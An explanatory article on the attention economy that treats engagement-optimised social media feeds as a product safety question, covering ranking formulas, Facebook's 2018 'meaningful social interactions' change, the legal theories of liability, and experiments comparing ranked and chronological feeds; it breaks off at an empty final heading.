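# The attention economy and engagement optimisation as a product safety problem

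## How attention is sold and what product safety law asks

The attention economy is the set of markets in which companies attract people's attention, usually with a free service, and sell it, usually to advertisers. Social media feeds, video sites and many mobile games work this way. These companies earn more when people stay longer or return more often, so they closely track engagement, meaning any recorded behaviour they treat as use, such as minutes spent, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing content, features or model behaviour to raise those metrics.

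Public debate about these services long centred on which posts companies should remove. A newer argument treats the service itself as a product that can be dangerous by design, like a car or a heater. On this view, an endless feed might injure someone even if every post in it is harmless. American states, parents and school districts have sued on that claim, and European regulators are pursuing a version of it. Companies respond that people use what they value, and researchers still disagree about how much harm there is.

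### Attention as a scarce good

In a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information, the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the idea its standard form: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He illustrated it with his neighbours' pair of rabbits, which soon multiplied. A world with many rabbits has little lettuce, and information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints long passages of the essay.

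Simon also observed that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and urged friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the hours spent reading it. Simon concluded that an information system helps an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A social feed does this in one sense, since it reduces an enormous supply of posts to a screenful. But Simon's ideal system was supposed to spare its users' attention, and the owner of a feed earns money from the attention it takes up.

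Later economic models keep Simon's premise. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) assumes that total attention is limited, while anyone can copy a digital item at almost no cost. Companies with unlimited material to show then compete for a fixed number of waking hours.

Selling attention is much older than the internet. The penny newspapers of the 1830s charged readers very little and relied on advertising revenue, and broadcasters later sold advertisers access to audiences whose size they estimated from samples. Online platforms record what each person does and sell advertising slots one at a time. They can also change the product for some users and see within days whether those users stay longer.

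### What a minute is worth

The revenue of an advertising platform is a product of four numbers:

daily revenue = users × minutes per user × adverts per minute × price per advert

A hypothetical platform has 100 million daily users, who each stay 40 minutes and see one advert a minute. It charges half a cent per advert, so it earns $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If every user stays one more minute a day, revenue rises by $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year. The company's costs barely rise, because its users write the posts.

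Real figures are larger. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, reported advertising revenue of $59.36 billion for the second quarter of 2026, out of $60.80 billion in all. Some 3.60 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in June. That comes to about 18 cents per person per day. (By the third quarter, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported, total revenue had reached $64.60 billion and daily users 3.64 billion.)

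An internal Meta document from 2022, shown to jurors in Los Angeles by a plaintiff's lawyer, projected that average daily use of Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the local news site KQ2 and the legal newspaper Daily Journal. As an illustration, if 46 minutes were the average across all of Meta's apps, each minute would bring in about 0.4 cents per person, and one more minute a day from everyone would be worth roughly $5 billion a year.

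That figure is probably too high, because it assumes an extra minute earns as much as an average one. Advertisers have limited budgets, so a glut of new slots should push prices down. Over the year to mid-2026, however, Meta showed 14% more adverts and charged 12% more for each, which together roughly account for its 27% growth in advertising revenue. Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user saw about 11% more adverts. Meta's results do not show whether this came from longer use, denser advertising or both.

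Subscription services, like those funded by advertising, have an incentive to keep people using them. They collect the same fee however long a customer watches, but people who stop using a service tend to cancel it. If customers pay $10 a month and 5% of them leave each month (invented numbers again), the average customer stays 20 months and pays $200. If only 4% leave each month, the average customer pays $250. So Netflix starts the next episode automatically, and the language app Duolingo, which sells subscriptions, counts the days in a row on which a learner has practised. The incentive to add more hours is weaker than with advertising, though, because once a subscriber is certain to renew, another hour of use earns nothing and costs something to serve.

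### How a feed is ranked

A ranking algorithm is the program that decides which posts a person sees first. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that a post's position strongly affects how often users like or repost it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the usual sequence of steps in ranking, and X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code for its own version.

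1. The company removes posts that break its rules and picks out candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The starting pool can run to billions of items. The last stage of ranking on Instagram handles a few hundred.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how the user would react to each candidate. X's model predicts fifteen reactions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it.
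3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols the score is s = Σ wⱼpⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of reaction j and wⱼ its weight. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.
4. The program sorts the candidates by score, makes some adjustments for variety, and shows the top of the list.

The company sets its priorities through the weights, as Facebook did in 2018 when it decided to give more points for comments than for likes. Twitter released its weights in 2023. CSMaP, New York University's research centre on social media and politics, passed on one interpretation of them, in which a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. The example below applies those weights to two posts, using invented probabilities and leaving out all other reactions.

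| Reaction | Weight | Photograph of a friend's baby | Insult aimed at a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.10 | 4% → 0.02 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% → 0.02 | 2% → 0.02 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% → 0.135 | 3% → 0.81 |
| Score | | 0.255 | 0.85 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photograph, but the insult still scores more than three times as high. Replies are a measurable proxy for something the company cannot observe directly, but people reply to things that annoy them.

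Some proxies are worse than others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out lingering. He welcomed the omission because people cannot help staring at trashy content that they would never choose to share. X's current list of predicted reactions includes lingering, but its published description gives no weights. Moehring and colleagues list quality ratings and predicted survey answers among the other signals that feeds could use besides engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) notes that modern feeds generally optimise for more than engagement, but describes Twitter's as mostly based on it.

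### How experiments decide what stays

Companies settle most questions about ranking and features with A/B tests, which are randomised trials on their own users. A company gives a random group of users the new version and leaves another group on the old one, then compares the groups' averages after a week or more. If the chosen metric has risen by more than chance would explain, and no protected metric has got worse, the company releases the new version to everybody.

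*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta employees, describes this process on Instagram. Software tunes the ranking weights against a few "north-star" metrics, and engineers can add a new term to the formula within hours. One such term raises the score of posts that the model predicts the user will look at for more than ten seconds, with a bonus for posts that stand out from the rest of the batch. Over seven days, users whose feeds included the term and its bonus spent 1.65% more time in the feed than users whose feeds had neither, and opened the app 0.047% more often. For a person who spends an hour a day in the feed, 1.65% is about one minute, the same extra minute used in the revenue calculation, and it comes from just one of many terms.

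The same experiments suggest that the company does not simply maximise minutes. Chen and colleagues judge most changes by sessions, the number of separate visits, partly because reordering posts cannot easily inflate that number. Another term, which predicts whether a user will tap "See more" to ask for similar posts, went live although it cut time in the feed by 0.118%. This fits the deposition of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reported by Fortune (2026). He said that time spent was a major goal until about 2017 and that the company has mostly used other metrics since. Visits are still engagement, however, and a company can sell adverts against them. The 2022 document with its rising minutes also fits his account less well, though Zuckerberg testified that time spent served as a measure of success against competitors such as TikTok.

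An A/B test can show that people stayed or returned, but not why. A change may have helped them find news of their friends or made the app harder to put down, and either would raise the same metric. Engineers who keep whichever version scores higher can therefore end up with features that exploit weak self-control, even if nobody set out to build them. A seven-day average can also hide damage that builds over months or falls on a small minority of users. This is one reason to favour the remedy that Moehring and colleagues propose, which is to keep a group of users off new changes for at least a year and publish the comparison.

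Tests of this kind also shape the features around the feed. Regulators and plaintiffs call several of these features addictive design because they are said to encourage compulsive use. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Push notifications alert users on their phones while they are doing something else. Streaks count consecutive days of use and reset to zero after a missed day. Like counts show how many people approved of a post. The commercial purpose of such features is clear, but how strongly they affect self-control is a question for psychological experiments.

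Companies judge features that reduce use by the same metrics. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 about a prompt that suggests a break after long scrolling. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* that Volichenko's team wanted the prompt switched on by default for younger teenagers, because few people turn on an optional feature. The team did not get approval: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." This is one former employee's account, given in a lawsuit against the company. Meta has since made the prompt a default for teenagers, with the separate teen accounts it launched in 2024.

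### What a court or regulator has to decide

Product safety law developed around physical goods. When a heater sets fire to a curtain, the dispute is usually about whether the maker could have foreseen the danger, whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, whether the maker gave an adequate warning, and whether the fault caused the fire. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compares feeds with cars, where the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable.

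Causation is harder to prove for an app than for a heater. Investigators can often trace a fire to a heater, but depression and poor sleep have many causes, and a teenager may turn to the phone because they are already unhappy. A claimant has to show both that the product can cause this kind of injury and that it did so in the particular case.

American law allows several kinds of claim, which differ in what the claimant must prove. Under strict liability, a maker is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. A design defect is a fault in the design of the whole product line, rather than an error in making one unit. Many states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In a negligence claim, the claimant must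 show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so internal research and emails are important evidence. Failure to warn, the claim that a company knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users, can be brought under strict liability or negligence.

Consumer deception law concerns what a company told the public. If executives called a product safe for teenagers while their own studies suggested otherwise, a state attorney general can often bring a case without proving that any particular teenager fell ill. Risk regulation applies even earlier, before anyone has proved an injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers to society as a whole, and regulators can fine a platform that fails to do so.

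American claimants first face two obstacles. One is whether an app counts as a product at all, since the older cases concern physical objects. Courts have disagreed, and negligence claims partly avoid the problem. The European Union addressed it in 2024 with a revised product liability directive that defines software as a product. The other obstacle is the legal protection of speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects at least some editorial choices. Claimants therefore focus on design. Their theory concerns what Moehring and colleagues call harmful *usage*, meaning compulsive use or lost sleep that hurts a person even if no single item in the feed is objectionable.

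### The safety argument in five premises

Put together, the case for treating engagement optimisation as a safety fault runs as follows.

1. A company's revenue depends on how much attention its product holds.
2. The company therefore tunes the product, through ranking and experiments, towards whatever holds more attention.
3. Some of that tuning works by exploiting weaknesses in self-control, so that people use the product more than they planned or would choose on reflection.
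4. The additional use harms some of them.
5. The company could have foreseen the harm, and a safer design was available that would have kept the product useful.

A company that earns 98% of its money from advertising almost certainly depends on attention for its revenue. There is also good evidence that companies tune their products to increase revenue, though they also track quality and sometimes accept less user time to improve it.

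Real disagreement begins with self-control. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, testifying in February 2026, defended the "basic assumption" that people use a thing more if it is valuable to them. That may well be true, but people can also use a thing more without it being valuable to them. Zuckerberg gave an example in a 2018 company note, quoted by Moehring and colleagues, which said that posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement even when people say afterwards that they dislike them.

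Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, offer a simple model of how use and benefit come apart. Each further post costs the user more than the one before, in time and effort, and the user reads on for as long as

interest ≥ β × cost of the next post

A far-sighted user has β = 1 and counts the full cost of viewing a post, while a user with a self-control problem has a smaller β and discounts that cost. Lee and Sundaram set the cost of the post in position R at ((R − 1)/(D − 1))², where D determines how scarce attention is. With D = 101 and an interest of 0.25 in every post, both invented for illustration, the far-sighted user stops after 51 posts and a user with β = 0.5 stops after 71. The platform gets 39% more views from the second user, but that user's net benefit is about 6.1 units rather than 8.5, because the cost of each of the last twenty posts exceeds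 its benefit. The model assumes the self-control problem, so it cannot show whether real people have it, or how many do, but it does show why a company cannot infer benefit to users directly from its usage figures.

Even if people overuse these products, harm must be proved separately. A court would not recognise an hour of regretted scrolling as an injury. The stronger claims concern problematic use, especially by children. This is use that a person struggles to limit and that disrupts sleep, school, work or relationships.

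Critics have proposed safer designs but have limited evidence that they work. Moehring and colleagues would give more weight to deliberate signals, such as survey answers, and they warn that the most popular alternative, a chronological feed, rewards accounts that post constantly. Edelson, who wants safer feeds, concedes, "We don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer."

Some legal routes don't need all five premises. A strict liability claim over design generally needs the last three, with proof that the design harmed a specific person. A deception case can succeed if what a company told the public differed from what it knew, even if no better feed was possible. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator can act on a risk to the public without identifying an injured user.

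## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed, the scrolling list of posts where people spend most of their time on the service, around a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders rarely learn how a company weights its ranking formula, but they know a good deal about this one because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed many internal documents to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. The Wall Street Journal published the first stories based on them that September as the Facebook Files, and a group of 17 news organisations later obtained redacted copies.

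### The aim, and the decline behind it

Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on 11 January 2018. He told product teams to stop concentrating on "helping you find relevant content" and instead help people have more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher. It would prioritise posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses, whose reach would shrink. It would also continue to demote posts that beg for comments.

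Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve well-being. He cited research suggesting that talking with people online is good for users and that passively watching videos may not be. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result.

Employees also discussed a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that posts people wrote themselves had been declining for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professionally made video had contributed. One employee connected the two motives in a training video, saying "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

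The two motives can coexist, since a company that wants loyal customers has some reason to care whether they are happy. They conflict when a post provokes many comments but leaves everyone in a worse mood.

### The points

The team had just over a month to choose the weights. Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 on how it did so. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and found that people cared more about who responded than how. It also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights were therefore based partly on what users valued and partly on what kept them posting.

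For the first half of 2018 the scale was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. (Hagey and Horwitz report the same scale, except that they put some event replies at 30.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

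The ranking program favoured posts that it predicted would earn many of these points. The formula ignored whether a comment was friendly, so a six-word insult added as many points to a post as thirty likes.

Suppose the program has two posts to place in someone's feed. One is a friend's photographs from a walking holiday, and the other is a different friend's furious post about a plan to close a local road. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out all the other factors in Facebook's formula.

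| Interaction | Points | Holiday photographs | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% → 0.20 | 8% → 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% → 0.01 | 2% → 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% → 0.30 | 4% → 1.20 |
| Score | | 0.71 | 1.75 |

If every interaction counted equally, the photographs would outscore the angry post, 0.252 to 0.190. Under the 2018 weights, the angry post scores about two and a half times as much as the photographs, and more than two thirds of its score comes from comments. The closeness multiplier lowers the angry post's score to 0.525, below that of the photographs, if the people likely to respond are strangers to its author. If they belong to the same group as the author, the post scores 0.875 and still ranks higher.

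The change succeeded at first by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 indicated it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. Metz cites a note from November 2019 that credits the change with increases in daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts conflict on time spent, unless people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. The gains were also uneven. In India the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook had selected 11 countries where it put more video back in the feed. The announced purpose of MSI was well-being, but early in 2019 the ranking team judged it by visits, concluding that optimising for it "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

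### Outrage and the political parties

Complaints began within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of remarks that white people supposedly tend to make, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's stories on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers.

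Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own staff reported in a November 2018 research memo that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. This correlation cannot prove that the 2018 weights caused the pattern, because upsetting news might attract both clicks and bad-tempered comments under any ranking system. The memo is much better evidence of what the company knew. Its author told colleagues that Facebook's incentives did not appear "to be aligned with our mission" and compared the feed to fast food.

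Other researchers at the company reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This gives a reason to doubt a formula that gives reshares heavy weight, though it does not measure how much more of this content the formula spread. The company's surveys come closer to testing the stated aim. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had gone down. One memo did record a benefit: users found posts from close connections more meaningful and more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances.

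The complaints from political parties are the hardest part of the disclosures to weigh. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several countries had told the company. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

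These are politicians' own explanations for why they became nastier, and a party has reason to blame somebody else for that. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, with no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had a different complaint. He believed Facebook wanted to hold back conservative content, and he dated the trouble to mid-2017, before the new ranking existed.

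Still, the parties described a plausible mechanism. If a ranking formula rewards posts that start arguments, people who write posts for a living will write more of them, and the overall pool of posts will become angrier, even for users who never comment. An experiment that changes only what some readers see would miss this effect.

### The weight of the angry reaction

Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions beside the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced what happened to the "angry" reaction.

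| Date | Points for an "angry" reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Staff suspected a problem early on, and one warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and false health claims. A proposal to give emojis different values circulated that July, but the company decided at the last minute not to adopt it worldwide. "The voice of caution won out," a staff member later wrote. A second attempt that year also failed.

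Facebook gave the "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, but it gave "love" the same weight, on the theory that any emoji takes more effort than a like. The headline claim that it prized anger five times as highly as approval therefore needs some correction. Techdirt, in *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, described engineers deciding how to weight several new signals at once. Anger was also rare. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. At the original weights, angry clicks would have supplied under 2% of the points from the three together. They mattered because they were concentrated on a small set of bad posts. In the worked example, if all the emoji reactions to the road post were angry, cutting their weight to zero would lower its score from 1.75 to 1.35, but its comments would still keep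 it above the photographs.

After Facebook made the cut, which it had put off for more than a year, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were just as active. This is the best evidence in the disclosures that a safer design was available. Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of these effects, and Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time: it raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments. So it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the change to the angry reaction alone.

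Executives also considered how the choice would look. A planning document from July 2020 records that the team consulted the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". This shows that public relations influenced the discussion, but it doesn't rule out better reasons for the decision.

### Fixes that Facebook adopted, delayed or refused

Staff pushed hardest for a fix to how Facebook's formula handled chains of reshares. The formula included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's ranking if the program predicted that people further down the chain would comment on it or share it. The term could promote a post to someone who would get nothing from it, because that person might pass it on to others who would quarrel over it.

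Early tests indicated that weakening the term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It also made changes in a few countries where it feared violence, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. The integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, wanted to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the options to Zuckerberg and wrote up the meeting for colleagues in April 2020. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote, and the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

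Stepanov's memo is her own summary, written for her team, and it also records that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But it is unusually direct evidence, from someone who was present, that the company would accept a less divisive feed only if it did not noticeably reduce engagement. Sixteen months later, in August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

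Some faults in the ranking system look more like accidents. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's standard penalty for a suspect post was to halve its score, which still left the highest-scoring posts far above the average. Live video could receive a weight of up to 600 because Facebook wanted people to adopt it. The company capped that weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

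The documents are consistent with motives other than engagement. In the Gizmodo article *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin say Facebook dropped some feed changes out of political caution, though Facebook denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, rejected the charge that Facebook ignores its own research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), he accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that some ideas from researchers have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That is true at any large company, and a memo proposing a fix does not show that the fix was good. His argument is weaker for the angry reaction, where Facebook's data scientists found no loss of activity, and for Stepanov's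 memo, in which the drawback that mattered was lost engagement.

Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from October 2021, repeats the company's claim that research on users' well-being drove the 2018 change. It concedes that showing more posts from friends and family means showing more from the "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It points out that American polarisation began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. It concludes that a ranking change on one platform cannot explain divisions across a whole society. That is probably true, but the employees whom Hagey and Horwitz quote made a narrower claim, that the new formula rewarded angry posts on Facebook.

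Facebook's best evidence of good faith is that it accepted a drop in the time people spent on the platform. Facebook (2018) told investors on 31 January that it had already made changes, including showing fewer viral videos, that reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. On the earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said this was roughly 5% of time spent and that some of the quality changes had also reduced the number of daily users in certain countries.

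These losses were real, but Facebook incurred them in the last quarter of 2017, before the new ranking began. They show that Facebook was willing to lose some of users' time, but not that the MSI change was a sacrifice, and the November 2019 note suggests that the change helped revenue. Zuckerberg also made a commercial argument to investors. He said that people will put up with an advert to see something they care about but tend to skip a viral video once an advert appears, and he described conversation and connection, rather than time itself, as the main driver of the business. If he was right, Facebook had replaced one kind of engagement with a more profitable kind.

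For a product safety claim, the ranking documents mostly help to show what the company foresaw and what alternatives it had. They are weak on injury, because they deal with anger and falsehood in public debate, and a court would struggle to treat either as damage to a particular person. (Haugen's disclosures about teenagers' mental health are a separate matter.)

### Switching the ranking off in 2020

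Measuring ranking's effect on users requires disabling it for some of them at random, which Facebook had done internally. A May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, reports that use "immediately drops" wherever the company disables ranking. Its author thought ranking was probably good, but worried that hiding posts from dull acquaintances led people to add hundreds of these acquaintances as friends and share less about their personal lives. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

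*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academic researchers ran with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. For three months from late September, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed. The researchers compared what the two groups saw and did, and surveyed their political attitudes.

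People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and did less while they were there. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feeds on both platforms showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The drop in incivility fits what Facebook's employees had said about the ranking, but the rise in untrustworthy material does not, and it is a reason not to assume that a chronological feed is the safe design.

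The study found no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, or in how far apart people stood on the issues. Andrew Guess discussed the wider project in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Companion experiments removed reshared posts, which had worried Facebook's data scientists, or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and neither treatment changed political attitudes. Some evidence points the other way. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found an effect from reranking hostile partisan posts on X.

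The result is good evidence that three months without ranking has little effect on an individual's politics in the middle of an election, but it is poor evidence about the parties' complaint, because publishers and politicians still wrote for the ranked feed that nearly everyone else had. People in the chronological group therefore read posts from authors who faced the same incentives as before. The experiment also came too late to test the 2018 formula, since Facebook had by then weakened downstream MSI for political posts and was removing the angry reaction from the score.

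Around the election, Facebook introduced emergency "break glass" measures, including limits on live videos that its systems predicted might be about the vote. It lifted some when conditions calmed and kept others until February 2021. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these measures reduced the misinformation in the ranked feeds of the study's control group. Readers of the original paper might conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from untrustworthy news better than a chronological feed does, even though the study partly tested a temporary, stricter version of that algorithm.

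Guess and colleagues defended their results as a comparison with the algorithm Facebook actually ran in those months, and noted that they had cautioned in the paper against extending them to other periods. Both sides can be right, but the criticism applies most to the finding about untrustworthy sources and much less to the fall in time spent, which agrees with Facebook's own earlier tests. The effect on polarisation remains an open question because nobody ran the same experiment against the 2018 feed.

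## Twitter's feed compared with what users say they want

People used Facebook less when researchers switched off its ranking in 2020, but that does not show whether they lost anything they valued. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. On that view, a person who spends longer with a ranked feed prefers it. Stated preferences are what people say they want. If a feed built on revealed preferences also gave people what they say they want, it would be harder to argue that it exploits weak self-control. In 2023, researchers compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, tweet by tweet.

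### The audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American adults through an online survey marketplace in February 2023. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline while an overlay stopped them reading ahead. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological list was the baseline because it depends on whom people follow, not on the ranking program's predictions of what they will react to.

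Participants then rated every tweet in a survey that mixed the two lists in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the opposing side, and whether it made them think better or worse of people on the left and the right. Last, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). The wording of the questions is in the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues. People could take part up to four times, so the 806 participants supplied 1,730 pairs of timelines.

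The researchers averaged each person's answers for each timeline and took the difference between the two timelines. They report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the scores for chronological timelines varied between participants. If those scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD would move a timeline from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline minus chronological (SD) |
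|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All of these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes tested. The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tests whether its ranking brings people back, and people ought to come back to things that make them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

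Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the service. Yet users said they liked the ranked feed only very slightly better than the chronological one overall. They liked its political tweets somewhat less, and those tweets were also much angrier than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

The hostility figure is less clear than the anger figures. Milli and colleagues counted every non-political tweet as free of hostility, so a timeline with more politics in it would score higher even if its tone were the same. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they had to judge tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets instead, which makes it less likely that participants' own politics distorted their judgement of what authors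 were expressing.

A harder problem is that the ranking program influences both lists, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has already shown them. The baseline therefore only partly reflects users' free choices.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked timeline. It also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' own feelings changed in the same direction.

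Almost all of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's side. Attacks by the reader's side remained about as common as before. The new timeline also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side. People seem to have objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their side, and a company that ranked posts this way might make its feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

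The researchers fixed much of this with a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets that did not attack the other side. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side. However, the tie-break reflects the researchers' judgement about what is good for public debate rather than what users asked for.

The simulation was an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, and it could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Nobody used the resulting feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with it. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 specialists from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking formula can improve retention. However, few users answer surveys, so companies find survey answers harder to predict than clicks.

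### How longer visits can bring less benefit

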